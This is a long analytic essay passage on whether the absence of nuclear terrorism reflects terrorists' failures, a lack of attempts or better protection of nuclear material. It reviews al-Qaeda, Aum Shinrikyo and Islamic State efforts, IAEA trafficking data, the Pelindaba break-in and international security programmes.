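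After the Taliban fell, a CIA team under Rolf Mowatt-Larssen spent two years examining what al-Qaeda had left behind. According to Bunn and colleagues, the team found that al-Qaeda had a focused nuclear weapons programme under Abdel Aziz al-Masri, who reported directly to al-Zawahiri. A Pakistani network that included a former commander of the country's main spy agency was helping. The programme had reached the stage of crude but sensible tests of conventional explosives in the desert.

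American intelligence agencies reached their most alarming judgements before they had most of this evidence. In October 2001 they assessed that a crude bomb was "well within" al-Qaeda's capabilities if the group could get the material. In November CIA analysts judged that the group "probably had access to nuclear expertise and facilities". An official commission that reviewed the intelligence in 2005 reported that, after the Afghan finds, analysts thought al-Qaeda had made "meaningful progress on its nuclear agenda". Bunn (2008) was more cautious in his Senate testimony, *The Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*. He saw no convincing evidence that any terrorist group had ever obtained a nuclear weapon or the material for one, or that al-Qaeda had assembled the necessary expertise. He said some of its senior operatives seemed confused about nuclear matters.

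Al-Qaeda kept trying to get a nuclear bomb after it lost its Afghan base. From late 2002 its cell in Saudi Arabia negotiated to buy three objects it believed were Russian nuclear bombs. Leaders under loose house arrest in Iran, among them al-Masri and Sayf al-Adl, told the cell to go ahead if a Pakistani expert with the right equipment confirmed they were genuine. The group also obtained a ruling from a radical Saudi cleric, Nasir al-Fahd, that permitted the use of nuclear weapons against American civilians. The Saudi authorities then arrested al-Fahd and the cell's leader. As far as Bunn and colleagues know, American intelligence never identified the Pakistani expert.

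Allison quotes Mueller as saying that the evidence of al-Qaeda's nuclear intentions ranges from the "ludicrous to the merely dubious". That goes too far, given the meeting with the scientists and al-Fahd's published ruling. Mueller has a better case on how far the group got, because most of what the public knows about the desert tests and the Saudi deal comes from George Tenet, then director of the CIA, and Mowatt-Larssen. The footnotes in Bunn and colleagues lead back to Tenet's memoir, a paper by Mowatt-Larssen and a report he co-wrote. Both men knew the intelligence at first hand, but they had also raised the alarm.

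On either view, al-Qaeda failed every time to get the material for a bomb. Neither al-Qaeda nor Aum ever had uranium to work with, so the dispute between Allison and Mueller over whether a terrorist team could turn it into a bomb remains open.

### Chechen fighters and the Islamic State

Most of the evidence that Chechen groups sought a bomb comes from Russian officials. In October 2001 General Igor Valynkin, whose force guarded Russia's nuclear weapons, confirmed that terrorist teams had twice scouted storage sites whose locations were a state secret. The state newspaper later reported two more incidents, involving trains that carried warheads. In 2007 Anatoly Safonov, President Putin's envoy on counter-terrorism, said that Russia knew "with evidence and facts in hand" that terrorists were trying to get nuclear weapons.

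These officials served a government that was at war in Chechnya and gained from presenting its enemies as part of international terrorism. But Valynkin's statement is more believable than Safonov's, because admitting that strangers had found his secret depots was probably embarrassing. Neither statement establishes what the scouts wanted. Chechen fighters did use radioactive material once, to make a threat without an explosion. In 1995 they buried a container of caesium in a Moscow park and told a television crew where to find it.

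Bunn mentions another Russian case that may have had a link to terrorists. A 2003 trial revealed that a businessman had offered $750,000 for stolen plutonium on behalf of a foreign client. Nobody has publicly identified the client, and the headline of a report that Bunn cites calls the people sentenced "plutonium con artists".

At its height, the Islamic State had more money, territory and people than al-Qaeda ever did, and it had shown that it could manage large, long-term projects, which most terrorist groups cannot. Yet Bunn and colleagues found no publicly available evidence of a significant nuclear weapons effort. In 2015 the group's English-language magazine published a fantasy about buying a bomb from corrupt Pakistani officials. For more than a year some of its members also tried to buy "red mercury", a nonexistent substance that swindlers have sold to would-be bomb-makers for decades.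 These attempts may show an interest in nuclear weapons, but they also show how little these members knew about them. When the group took Mosul in 2014, it seized some uranium compounds from the university, but the International Atomic Energy Agency judged them to be low-grade.

The discovery that most alarmed analysts came in November 2015, when Belgian police found that operatives involved in that month's Paris attacks had secretly filmed hours of video of a senior official's home. The official worked at SCK-CEN, a Belgian research centre that held a substantial amount of highly enriched uranium. The attackers may have planned to kidnap him or his family and force him to let them into the centre, but investigators never confirmed a motive. Some press reports described a plot to make a dirty bomb, but Bunn and colleagues say there is no clear evidence for or against that. Another reason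 for concern in Belgium was that Ilyass Boughalab had left a job in the vital areas of a Belgian nuclear power plant to fight in Syria.

### How many attempts there were

Bunn counted three to six known attempts in the fifteen years before 2006. The histories above give the same range, depending on how strictly one defines an attempt.

| Episode | Evidence | Step that failed | An attempt to get a bomb or its material? |
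|---|---|---|---|
| Aum in Australia and Russia, 1993–95 | Strong | Material, then time | Yes |
| Al-Qaeda's uranium deal, about 1994 | Fairly strong | Material | Yes |
| Al-Qaeda and the Pakistani scientists, 2001 | Strong for the meeting, moderate for the programme | Material, then time | Only if seeking expertise counts |
| Al-Qaeda's Saudi deal, 2002–03 | Moderate, mostly from former CIA officials | Material, then arrests | Yes |
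| Scouting of Russian warhead sites, 2001 | Weak | Nothing beyond scouting; purpose unknown | Only on a loose definition |
| Offer of $750,000 for plutonium, by 2003 | Good for the offer, weak for any terrorist link | Material | Only on a loose definition |
| Islamic State's filming in Belgium, 2015 | Strong for the filming, none for the purpose | Intent unproven | Only on a loose definition |

By a strict count, two groups made three attempts, and the other three episodes before 2006 bring the total to six. The only later candidate in the table is the Belgian video, although Bunn and colleagues also mention a real buyer from Sudan in a 2011 smuggling case in Moldova, without linking him to a group. Other incidents are impossible to classify. Terrorists attacked an American nuclear weapons base in Germany in 1977, but the base commander thought they were too lightly armed to steal anything.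 In November 2007 armed men broke into South Africa's Pelindaba site, which held hundreds of kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, and nobody has established what they wanted.

Other groups probably sought a bomb without being discovered. Intelligence officials later testified that Aum's members "were simply not on anybody's radar screen" before the subway attack, which led to the discovery of the group's nuclear plans. Al-Qaeda's programme became fully known only after American forces had overrun its camps. Mowatt-Larssen told Bunn and colleagues that the CIA would never have organised itself to hunt for such programmes without the September 11 attacks. These two efforts, the best documented, were discovered because the groups had committed mass murder by other means. If a group had looked for uranium in 1998, found none and quietly given up, there would very likely be no record of it.

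Attempts of that kind would strengthen the sceptics' case, since all of them must have failed. If there were twenty, Bunn's odds of one success in five would give only about a 1 percent chance that all of them failed, so the true odds of success would probably be much lower. None of the known cases of uranium or plutonium smuggling seems to have come close to a sale to a real buyer, but Bunn points out that these cases are a biased sample, because thieves who already have a buyer are the least likely to be caught. An undetected purchase is possible in principle, but any group that made one has now had two decades or more to use it.

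### The case that the danger was overestimated

American analysts once thought terrorists had reasons not to use a nuclear bomb. In 1975 Jenkins wrote that a nuclear explosion was the least likely of the nuclear threats from terrorists, because mass casualties would turn people against the cause. "You don't poison the city's water supply in the name of the popular front," he explained. In *The Potential for Nuclear Terrorism* (1977), he accepted that some groups had or could get the resources for nuclear terrorism, but he found no sign that any had tried to acquire the material and saw no "inexorable progression" towards its use. By 1986 this was the official view. That year's National Intelligence Estimate said that a few groups might be capable of setting off a nuclear device, and that what held them back was probably "behavioral".

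Analysts had believed that terrorists could get a bomb but would not want one. Aum and al-Qaeda showed that the second part was wrong. Both wanted a bomb and mass casualties, and the CIA concluded that the old political restraints did not bind al-Qaeda. Forecasters then combined this new evidence about intent with the old, untested estimate of ability and arrived at a very high probability. The case histories suggest that the estimate of ability was also wrong, because neither group could get the material.

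Bunn told the Senate in 2008 that, because two groups had sought a bomb in the previous fifteen years, "we must expect that others will in the future". Eighteen years later, no third group is publicly known to have made an effort on the scale of al-Qaeda's. Ferguson (2017), in *Manifestations of Power in Understanding the Risks of Nuclear and Radiological Terrorism*, thinks that most groups lack the motive because mass destruction can work against their aims. CSBA, a Washington think tank, judged that any credible plot would very probably come from al-Qaeda's central leadership. On that view, the danger depends on a handful of people.

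Even the groups that wanted a bomb spent most of their effort elsewhere. Aum turned to sarin. Al-Qaeda killed almost 3,000 people with hijacked airliners and, as Bunn acknowledges, seems to have concentrated on conventional attacks given the obstacles to building a bomb. The Islamic State used guns, suicide bombs and crude chemical weapons. Its Afghan branch claimed the March 2024 attack on a Moscow concert hall, in which gunmen with rifles and petrol killed more than 140 people. A leader who can carry out such an attack in a few months with a small team has little reason to commit his best people for years to a project that will probably fail.

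Terrorists may also get part of the benefit of a bomb without having one. In Kitfield's (2008) interview, *Expert says nuclear terrorism is not a major threat*, Jenkins said the threat lay more in Hollywood dramas and terrorist dreams than in reality, but that the fear it aroused still served the terrorists' main purpose. A National Defense University paper similarly suggests that al-Qaeda could already be presumed a nuclear power, since it had terrified Americans with a weapon it did not have.

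Jenkins's 2006 reversal, which Allison quoted against Mueller, was only partial. He had changed his mind about what terrorists wanted but still doubted they would get it. *Nuclear Terrorism, the Last 40 Years* (Jenkins 2016) argues that the threat is overblown and advises officials to treat it as a lesser part of a bigger problem, the spread and possible use of nuclear weapons by states. In his view, measures that keep governments from getting the bomb and protect existing stocks against theft would also largely deal with the terrorist threat.

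The review appeared alongside an essay by John Lauder, a former director of the CIA's Nonproliferation Center, who thought that the threat was growing and that governments should hedge against it now. Sokolski, the member of the 2008 commission who had played down its forecast, edited both essays in *The Nuclear Terrorism Threat* (Jenkins and Lauder 2016). His introduction says it would be a mistake to think either of them wrong, and that the trick is to decide which to emphasise and how much. That is too generous to both, because a threat can't be minor and mostly covered by existing policy while also growing and needing its own response. Events since 2016 have favoured Jenkins's view, though not conclusively. The Islamic State, the main reason for thinking in 2016 that the danger was rising, lost the last of its territory in Syria in 2019. Lauder could answer that this was the result of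 hedging.

### Whether a government would hand over a bomb

After September 2001 President Bush called rogue states "clearly the most likely sources" of nuclear weapons for terrorists, and this fear was part of the argument for invading Iraq. In *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, Lieber and Press (2013) tested it against the record of ordinary terrorism. A government would hand over a bomb only if it expected to stay hidden, but investigators have usually found out who carried out deadly attacks. *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, a Belfer Center policy brief on the same research, reports that the attackers were identified in 73 percent of past high-casualty attacks, and in 97 percent of attacks that killed ten or more people in the United States or on the territory of a major ally.

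The group's sponsor would be easy to identify. Few countries sponsor terrorism, few groups have several sponsors, and by Lieber and Press's count only one sponsor, Pakistan, has nuclear weapons or enough material to make them. A leader who understood this would expect the same retaliation for giving a bomb away as for using it himself.

Their figures come from attacks whose perpetrators often wanted the credit, whereas a government giving away a bomb would look for a group that could keep quiet. The stronger reason to expect that no government would do this is that it would have to trust the group with its own survival. Bunn had reached much the same view in 2006 but noted an exception. American intelligence thought that Saddam Hussein was unlikely to sponsor an unconventional attack on the United States unless his regime was about to fall or he wanted revenge for an invasion. By that reasoning,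 the invasion of Iraq risked provoking the kind of attack it was meant to prevent.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Study Downplays Threat of "Nuclear Handoff," But Nuclear Terrorism Threat Remains* (2013) replied that terrorists could still get a bomb or nuclear material without a state handing it over, which Lieber and Press hadn't denied. The threat of retaliation deters a president, but it does little to deter a guard who needs money or a retired scientist with a cause, like those who met bin Laden. The Wilson Center's *Deterring Nuclear Terrorism* observes that every path to a terrorist bomb depends on a state's deliberate act or negligence, so threats and inducements aimed at governments can also help reduce negligence.

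This debate matters less for the forecasts than it did for the Iraq war. If every request to a state were certain to fail, Bunn's estimate of the ten-year risk would drop only from 29 to 28 percent.

### Whether a group with a bomb would use it

Nearly all the forecasts assume that a group with a working bomb would set it off. According to UnHerd (2018), the economist Thomas Schelling, famous for his work on deterrence, raised the idea of nuclear terrorism in 1982 but later changed his mind, partly because he thought a group would gain more from using a bomb for blackmail and deterrence than from detonating it.

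*Between acquisition and use* (McIntosh and Storey, 2018) questions the assumption that a terrorist group that gets a bomb will use it. It argues that the group would have more attractive options than a direct attack, that its internal politics would make detonation unlikely, and that an attack would bring far greater threats on the group than it already faced. A reply, *Defending the "Acquisition-use presumption" in assessing the likelihood of nuclear terrorism* (2019), argues that all three points are unpersuasive and that analysts may still assume such a group would use the bomb.

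There is evidence both that al-Qaeda would have kept a bomb as a deterrent and that it would have used one. In November 2001 bin Laden told a Pakistani journalist that he had chemical and nuclear weapons and was keeping them as a deterrent. As far as anyone knows this was a bluff, but it shows that he saw value in having a bomb without using it. In 2003, however, al-Qaeda sought religious permission to use one, which it would not have needed for a deterrent. Blackmail is also harder for a group in hiding than for a state, because the group would have to prove that it had the bomb, and any proof would help the people hunting for it. A group that expected to lose the weapon might well decide to use it first.

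Bunn's 70 percent estimate for delivery and detonation already accounts for the chance that the group decides not to use the bomb. Halving it to allow for McIntosh and Storey's argument would cut his ten-year risk from 29 to about 16 percent. This would not help explain why there has been no nuclear terrorism so far, because no group has had a bomb to use.

### What present groups want

In Inkstick, Vivian Hagerty and Madeline Dement describe a scoring system they helped build for judging particular groups. They reject the assumption that every group wants a nuclear weapon. A user scores a group's leadership, tolerance of risk and record of learning new techniques. The spreadsheet then separately estimates whether the group would seek a bomb, whether it would try to buy, build or steal one, whether it would succeed, and whether it would persevere to the end. Bunn's model has no term for perseverance,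 and the case histories suggest that it should. Hagerty and Dement give the example of a leader who kills his only nuclear scientist for telling him to stop playing with the uranium.

Published evidence for such scores is thin. An article for the Middle East Policy Council criticized researchers for studying bomb technology and smuggling far more than the groups that might be buying. Public warnings don't supply the missing evidence. An article in War on the Rocks, written at the height of fear about the Islamic State, noted that experts had been saying "it's not a question of if, but when" for at least fifteen years. A 2026 UN Geneva article, whose headline says the threat has never been so high, counts dirty bombs as part of that threat.

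Bin Laden died in 2011 and al-Zawahiri, who had overseen the nuclear programme, died in 2022. But UN monitors reported in 2023 that most governments regarded Sayf al-Adl, one of the men who approved the Saudi purchase twenty years earlier, as al-Qaeda's new de facto leader. He presumably still sees the value of a nuclear weapon, though al-Qaeda has far less money and freedom of movement than it had in 2001.

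### What two failures can prove

Two groups, Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda, made sustained efforts to get a bomb, and two failures are weak evidence that such groups will keep failing. If a determined and capable group had an even chance of success, two groups would both fail one time in four. Another group might avoid Aum's diversion into mining and al-Qaeda's reliance on dubious dealers. The evidence that such groups are rare is stronger, because hundreds of organisations could have tried over several decades and only these two made a sustained effort.

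The more serious objection is that a war interrupted al-Qaeda's programme. In August 2001 the group had a safe base, a programme head who reported to its second-in-command, and new contacts in the Pakistani nuclear establishment. By December it had lost the base. Bunn counts the overthrow of the Taliban among the main reasons its chances of getting a bomb fell. Nobody knows what it would have achieved with five more years in Afghanistan.

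The war only partly explains al-Qaeda's failure to get a bomb. Al-Qaeda had been looking for uranium since about 1994 and had nothing to show for it when the war began seven years later, despite having money and, from 1996, a sanctuary. The Saudi deal shows that it could still pursue a purchase after the war had scattered it, but that it still relied on sellers whose goods were probably fake. It is most likely that al-Qaeda was some way from a bomb when the war began and that the war kept it from getting closer.

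The United States invaded Afghanistan because of the September 11 attacks, not to stop al-Qaeda's nuclear programme, of which it then knew little. The Japanese police were closing in on Aum over kidnapping and murder, and the coalition that destroyed the Islamic State's territory was responding to its conquests and massacres. It was plausibly more than luck that governments acted against all three groups over other crimes, because groups ruthless enough to want a nuclear bomb usually commit other atrocities first. The pattern would not hold for a group that kept quiet for the years the work would take, but neither Aum nor al-Qaeda was that patient.

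## Records of stolen material and of the measures to protect it

Neither Aum Shinrikyo nor al-Qaeda obtained weapons-usable material. Perhaps guards and locks kept it out of their reach, or hardly anyone was looking for it in the right places. Governments' reports of lost or stolen material, and the history of their efforts to protect the rest, help in judging which explanation is more likely.

### The thefts that came to light

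In 1995 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, set up a database of nuclear and other radioactive material that had escaped official control, with cases going back to 1993. Governments report to it voluntarily. In 2007 the agency published a list of the eighteen incidents up to 2006 that involved highly enriched uranium or plutonium.

Bunn told the Senate in 2008 that three of the eighteen cases on the IAEA's list looked like accidental losses rather than thefts. Two of the three were probably cases from 2005 that the IAEA had called "of little concern" for terrorism. In New Jersey someone had thrown away a package with 3.3 grams of highly enriched uranium, and a Japanese power plant had lost a detector containing 0.0017 grams. Bunn also knew of thefts that were missing from the list because the government concerned had never confirmed them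 to the agency, even though courts had convicted the thieves.

The agency has since begun sorting incidents by motive. The table combines the IAEA's (2019) breakdown for the years to 2018 with later totals from Nuclear Engineering International. The plutonium column leaves out the small amounts in smoke detectors and scientific instruments.

| Motive | All incidents, 1993–2018 | Highly enriched uranium | Plutonium | All incidents, 1993–2025 |
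|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trafficking or malicious use, confirmed or likely | 285 | 12 | 2 | 359 |
| Unclear | 965 | 3 | 1 | 1,120 |
| Neither | 2,247 | 18 | 1 | 3,147 |
| Total | 3,497 | 33 | 4 | 4,626 |

Of the 3,497 incidents recorded to 2018, 37, or about 1 percent, involved material usable in a nuclear bomb, and half of those were unrelated to crime. The totals reported in newspapers consist mostly of other incidents. According to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026), 14 percent of all incidents to the end of 2025 involved nuclear material of any kind, and most of the lost or stolen items were radioactive sources from industry and medicine, which are relevant to dirty bombs.

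Uranium and plutonium together account for eighteen of the cases with a criminal or unclear motive, only three more than the fifteen Bunn gave twelve years earlier. The IAEA warns against comparing its new categories with its old ones, so the comparison is rough, but the rate seems to have fallen from about one case a year to about one every four years. Power Technology's *IAEA reports 189 nuclear and radioactive material incidents in 2019* gives the same counts of trafficking cases, twelve and two, a year later.

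The quantities were small compared with what a bomb requires. According to Bunn, a gun-type bomb needs roughly 50 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and the Nagasaki bomb held about six kilograms of plutonium. Most seizures have been of a few grams, and the last one measured in kilograms was in 1994, according to Physics Today. That December, police in Prague found 2.7 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

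Smugglers often claimed to have more material than they were caught with. In February 2006 the Georgian authorities arrested a Russian, Oleg Khinsagov, with about 100 grams of uranium enriched to 89 percent, and he said he had kilograms for sale. The IAEA also saw signs in some cases that the seized material was a sample from a larger stock. Yet no government has reported seizing kilograms since 1994. Sellers have a reason to exaggerate, and most of these larger stocks probably never existed, but even one real stock would be a serious worry.

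### Thefts that nobody noticed

Seizures are a biased sample of thefts because only unlucky or careless thieves are caught. German police made two of the best-known seizures by posing as buyers. According to Atomic Archive's *Information on Nuclear Smuggling Incidents*, undercover officers intercepted about 0.4 kilograms of plutonium at Munich airport in 1994. A similar operation in nearby Landshut turned up less than a gram of highly enriched uranium and 120 pellets of low-enriched uranium. Because the buyers were police, these cases show that someone could steal plutonium but not whether terrorists were trying to buy it.

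Bunn pointed out that nearly all the stolen uranium and plutonium that police had seized over the years had never been missed, and its owners learned of the theft only from the arrest. In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, an engineer at a nuclear institute in Podolsk, near Moscow, took home about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, in amounts small enough to fall within the losses that the plant's accounts allowed for. The police caught him by chance when they arrested some acquaintances of his for stealing batteries.

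Statisticians can sometimes estimate the size of a hidden population from the number of cases that appear in both of two independent counts. Here the two counts would be the thefts that sites noticed themselves and the thefts that the police uncovered. Because almost none appear in both, the method cannot set an upper limit on the number of thefts. The lack of overlap does indicate that, when most of these thefts took place, a site's own report that nothing was missing was very weak evidence that nothing had been stolen.

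American intelligence officials took the same view. Bunn quotes their 2006 assessment that undetected smuggling had probably occurred. In 2005 the CIA's director, Porter Goss, told Congress he could not assure it that thieves had not already taken enough material for a bomb. Goss had no evidence of such a theft, and meant only that the accounts were too imprecise to exclude one. The United States has the same difficulty with its own plutonium, and officially lists about two tonnes as unaccounted for. Factories that process tonnes of metal lose track of kilograms through residue in pipes and filters and through measuring errors, so a discrepancy in the records is weak evidence of theft, but it could also conceal one.

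NTI (2026), in *5 Data Points You Should Know from the 2026 NTI Index*, reported that insiders had played a part in nearly all documented cases of nuclear theft or sabotage. Only 26 of the 50 countries and areas with weapons-usable material or nuclear facilities require staff to report suspicious behaviour. An insider forced a reactor at the Doel nuclear power plant in Belgium to shut down in 2014, causing about €30 million of damage. Investigators spent seven years on the case and never had enough evidence to charge anyone.

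### The break-in at Pelindaba

Armed attackers have entered a site that held material for a bomb at least once. On the night of 8 November 2007, two teams attacked Pelindaba, a South African nuclear centre. According to Bunn, guards chased one team away. The other team, of four men, disabled the detection systems on the perimeter, cut through the fence and entered without setting off an alarm. They went to the emergency control centre and shot a worker in the chest. The worker raised the first alarm. The attackers spent 45 minutes inside the perimeter without meeting the security force and left through the hole they had made. Officials later arrested three people but soon released them without charge.

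Pelindaba held enough uranium for several gun-type bombs. Four men got through its outer defences, and Bunn thought an insider might have helped them. But they went to a control room, so the attack did not show whether the walls and locks around the uranium would have held. Thieves who had come for the uranium and had 45 minutes would presumably have tried to reach it.

South Africa had already refused American offers to remove the uranium or help guard it, and it did not publish the important details of its investigation. Bunn used the case to argue that the problem was not confined to the former Soviet Union. The case also makes it harder to credit international programmes with the absence of an attack, because governments can decline the help, as South Africa did for one of the most attractive targets in the world.

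### What governments did to protect the material

The Nunn-Lugar programme dealt first with finished weapons. Allison counts 22,000 short-range nuclear weapons in fourteen of the fifteen states that succeeded the Soviet Union, and 3,200 long-range ones in Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. All the short-range weapons went back to Russia, and the programme helped the three states get rid of the long-range ones. Allison credits the programme with both. However, Russia had brought the short-range weapons home by the middle of 1992, only months after Congress first funded the programme, so it must have done most of that work itself. The American contribution is much clearer for the long-range missiles and bombers and for the years of work on uranium and plutonium.

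Nuclear material was harder to protect than warheads because it was spread across so many laboratories and factories. Bunn told the Senate that at many former Soviet sites the difference between security in 1994 and in 2008 was "like night and day", but he also described poorly trained and sometimes suicidal guards, too little money, and conspiracies among staff. In 2006 President Putin dismissed a general who helped oversee the guarding of Russia's closed nuclear cities. According to the state newspaper, the general had been handing out passes that let people come and go without a search.

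Many universities and institutes ran small research reactors on highly enriched uranium, and Bunn thought these had some of the weakest security anywhere. Their used fuel was often still highly enriched and not radioactive enough to deter a thief who was willing to die. Thieves would usually have to extract the uranium chemically before they could use it in a bomb, but Bunn reasoned that a group able to build a bomb could probably do that too. Engineers can convert most of these reactors to low-enriched uranium, which is unsuitable for a bomb. About 130 reactors still used highly enriched uranium in 2008. By Allison's count, operators shut down or converted more than fifty between 2004 and the end of 2017.

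President Obama tried to speed up these measures by inviting heads of government to four Nuclear Security Summits between 2010 and 2016. Leaders from more than 50 countries attended, and Allison thinks the meetings worked because each leader had to announce something by a fixed date. More than 100 countries agreed to amend an old treaty that protected nuclear material during international transport. The amendment, in force since 2016, extends the treaty to material stored or used within a country. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) credits the summit years with a steady rise in funding for the IAEA's nuclear security office and with more requests from governments for outside reviews of their security.

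The most quoted measure of progress is the number of countries with weapons-usable material. Allison puts it at 52 in 1991, though Nunn, in Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Vol. 20 No. 2*, dates that figure to 1992. The number fell to 38 by 2009 and 24 by 2016, and is now 22. Fourteen countries gave up their material in the eighteen years before the first summit, another fourteen in the seven years that followed, and only two in the past ten years.

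Those figures are a poor measure of tonnage. Russia and the United States hold 79 percent of the world's weapons-usable material, and NTI estimated in 2016 that 83 percent of the total was military. Clearing out a laboratory in Vienna hardly changes the total, but Bunn's model places most of the danger at the worst-guarded sites, however small their stocks. On that view, removing 20 kilograms from a neglected university reactor could reduce the risk more than building a new fence around a hundred tonnes.

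However, the countries that gave up their stocks were not necessarily the ones to worry about. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *NTI Releases 2014 Index of Nuclear Materials Security* (2014) names seven that had eliminated or greatly reduced theirs in the previous two years: Austria, the Czech Republic, Hungary, Mexico, Sweden, Ukraine and Vietnam. Few people had worried about Sweden's stock. A government that agrees to send its uranium away is more likely than most to have guarded it properly, and North Korea, Pakistan and India were never likely to agree.

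Ukraine is the exception, and Allison's best example. In 2010 it had enough material for fifteen bombs, at sites including Sevastopol and Kharkiv. The United States used pressure and rewards to persuade President Viktor Yanukovych to give the material up, and in 2012 he announced at the second summit that it was all gone. Two years later Russia seized Crimea and armed groups took over government buildings in the east. Allison argues that if the material had still been there, those groups would have had the means to make nuclear bombs, or could have sold the core of one.

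Allison's scenario of fifteen bombs on the black market overstates what would probably have happened. Sevastopol fell to Russia, which already had thousands of nuclear weapons, and the government regained control in Kharkiv within days. The armed groups kept Donetsk and Luhansk, but Allison does not mention either as a site with material. Still, nobody in 2012 could have known where the front line would run. In 2022 Russian shells struck the Kharkiv institute that had held much of the uranium, and if it had still been there, engineers would have had to guard or move it under fire. Removing it was a cheap precaution that eliminated a real danger, though a smaller one than Allison described.

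### Whether protection explains the absence

Removing uranium from reactors certainly closed some routes to theft. Seizures measured in kilograms stopped after 1994, and the IAEA's *Nuclear Trafficking Latest Statistics Released* lists only one incident with highly enriched uranium or plutonium since the start of 2003. Meanwhile, the number of governments reporting to the agency's database grew from 91 in 2005 to 145, and border police installed many more radiation detectors. Because more people were looking and they found less, there was probably less stolen material in circulation. Russia's economic recovery may also have helped, because engineers who are paid on time have less reason to steal.

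But no attack came in the 1990s either, when guarding was at its worst. If poor guarding made an attack likely, the risk should have been highest then. Aum made enquiries in Russia in 1993 and 1994, before the Americans and Russians had improved security at more than a few sites, and it obtained no nuclear material.

A defender of the programmes can reply that hardly any capable group was looking for nuclear material at the time. Aum and al-Qaeda were only a few years old. Aum put much of its effort into an Australian sheep station, and al-Qaeda was negotiating over a cylinder in Sudan, so the neglected Russian stores may never have faced a serious attempt. By the time al-Qaeda had a proper nuclear programme, theft had become harder.

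This reply is plausible, but it weakens the case that the security programmes prevented later attacks. If there was no nuclear terrorism in the 1990s because there were few serious buyers, the same shortage could explain why there was none in the following decades, however well the material was guarded. The programmes can explain the later years only if the number of capable groups grew while the stores became safer. Allison thinks that the number of people with a motive to attack the United States multiplied after 2001. He is probably right, but few if any of them sought a nuclear weapon.

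The sites that nobody improved are another difficulty for the view that better protection prevented terrorists from stealing material. In 2008, after sixteen years of American help, Bunn still knew of stores with hardly any protection. As far as anyone knows, terrorists robbed none of them, and better guards cannot explain why. This is not conclusive, because many research reactors held too little uranium for a bomb and a group might not have known which sites were weak. It is still the most direct evidence available that something other than protection prevented thefts, most likely a lack of attempts.

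Governments hold most of the evidence that could settle whether protecting nuclear sites deterred terrorists. The best evidence would be a captured document or a confession showing that a group dropped a plan because a site was too well guarded. No such evidence is public about Aum or al-Qaeda, which both failed in their dealings with sellers long before they came near a guarded site. The closest case is from 2001, when strangers scouted the defences of Russian warhead depots and no attack followed. Guards may have deterred the strangers, but nobody has established who they were or what they wanted.

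The inventories that engineers make when they empty a site would also help. Engineers weigh the material they remove, and any shortfall against the site's records is a rough measure of past thefts. If the weights matched the records at dozens of formerly neglected sites, thefts must have been rare even when the sites were badly guarded, which would weaken the case that better guards made the difference. Large shortfalls at the worst sites would strengthen it. Laboratories can also sometimes trace seized uranium to the plant that produced it. If the samples that turned up after 2000 had been stolen in the early 1990s, the upgrades probably did stop the thefts.

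Mock attacks are less useful here. Many countries test their guards by sending a team to break in. Comparing results from before and after an upgrade would show how much harder the site had become to rob, but not whether anyone had wanted to rob it, which is the question in dispute.

On the public evidence, protection probably reduced the amount of stolen material for sale, which would have made it harder to buy. It may even have stopped an attack that nobody heard of. But even in the model built by Bunn, one of the programmes' strongest supporters, upgrades cut the ten-year risk only by half. The programmes could therefore have been well worth the money without being the main reason no attack happened.

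### Guards and the campaign against al-Qaeda

When Allison writes that prevention worked, he means both guarding uranium and hunting down al-Qaeda's leaders. Guarding uranium makes a bomb harder to get for every group, including those unknown to intelligence agencies. Hunting down al-Qaeda's leaders protects only against al-Qaeda, and it can create new enemies. Allison lists American strikes and raids in seven Muslim-majority countries among the developments that raised the risk.

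Allison gives more credit to the fighting than to the protection of nuclear material. After the September 2001 attacks, bin Laden urged his followers to outdo them, and Allison writes that the campaign that killed or captured most of al-Qaeda's leaders "first and foremost" prevented a larger attack. This is a notable concession, because his 2004 book argued that locking up the material could prevent nuclear terrorism. His view also fits the case histories better, because the loss of its Afghan base plainly interrupted al-Qaeda's programme and no one has shown that guarding material ever did.

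American spending followed the same priority. According to Allison, the budgets of the CIA and the sixteen other intelligence agencies doubled after 2001, and the FBI's tripled. The government also put 1,300 radiation detectors at its ports, though Bunn warned that a smuggler could easily shield highly enriched uranium from them. This money paid for protection against every kind of terrorism, so it was not all spent on preventing a nuclear attack.

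The campaign against al-Qaeda cannot explain the absence of nuclear terrorism in the 1990s, because it began later. Its gains are also less durable than those from securing nuclear material. A reactor that runs on low-enriched uranium uses fuel that cannot be made directly into a bomb, and it stays that way without further effort. The Taliban, however, returned to power in August 2021, and al-Zawahiri was living in Kabul when an American drone killed him less than a year later.

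### Since the end of American-Russian cooperation

In 2008 Bunn thought the greatest risks of theft were in the former Soviet Union, in Pakistan and at research reactors that used highly enriched uranium. The risk at research reactors has since fallen a good deal. The risks in the former Soviet Union and Pakistan have become harder to judge, and Iran is now a similar concern.

After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, the Obama administration cancelled the US Energy Department's work with its Russian counterpart. American and Russian specialists stopped exchanging methods for protecting warheads and material, disposing of plutonium and identifying possible terrorists. Writing at the end of 2017, Allison took some comfort from what remained, above all an anti-terrorism initiative that Bush and Putin had launched in 2006. The initiative eventually had 89 member countries, but it stopped work after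 Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The United States and Romania set up a successor, which has 63 members according to NTI. Russia, China and India are not among them.

Russia may still guard its stores well. It has paid for its own security for years, and the upgraded fences and alarms remained after the American visitors left, but outsiders can no longer check. The break in cooperation is hard to use as a test of whether protection matters. Thefts should rise if standards slip, but the break has also made Russian thefts less likely to come to anyone's attention, and in 2025 only 34 of the 145 governments in the IAEA's database reported any incidents. A few years without reported thefts in Russia would therefore be weak evidence that the stores were safe.

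On 15 September 2026 NTI (2026) published the latest edition of its Nuclear Security Index, which scores countries on how well they protect nuclear material and facilities. NTI reported that nuclear security had deteriorated sharply in both Russia and the United States. *미·러 핵 안보 급격히 악화…북한·이란 최하위권* (2026), a summary by the South Korean broadcaster SBS, gives the scores out of 100. The United States fell from 76 to 66, the largest drop NTI has recorded for any country, and Russia fell 7 points to 47. Among the 22 countries with weapons-usable material, Iran came second from last with 31 and North Korea last with 25.

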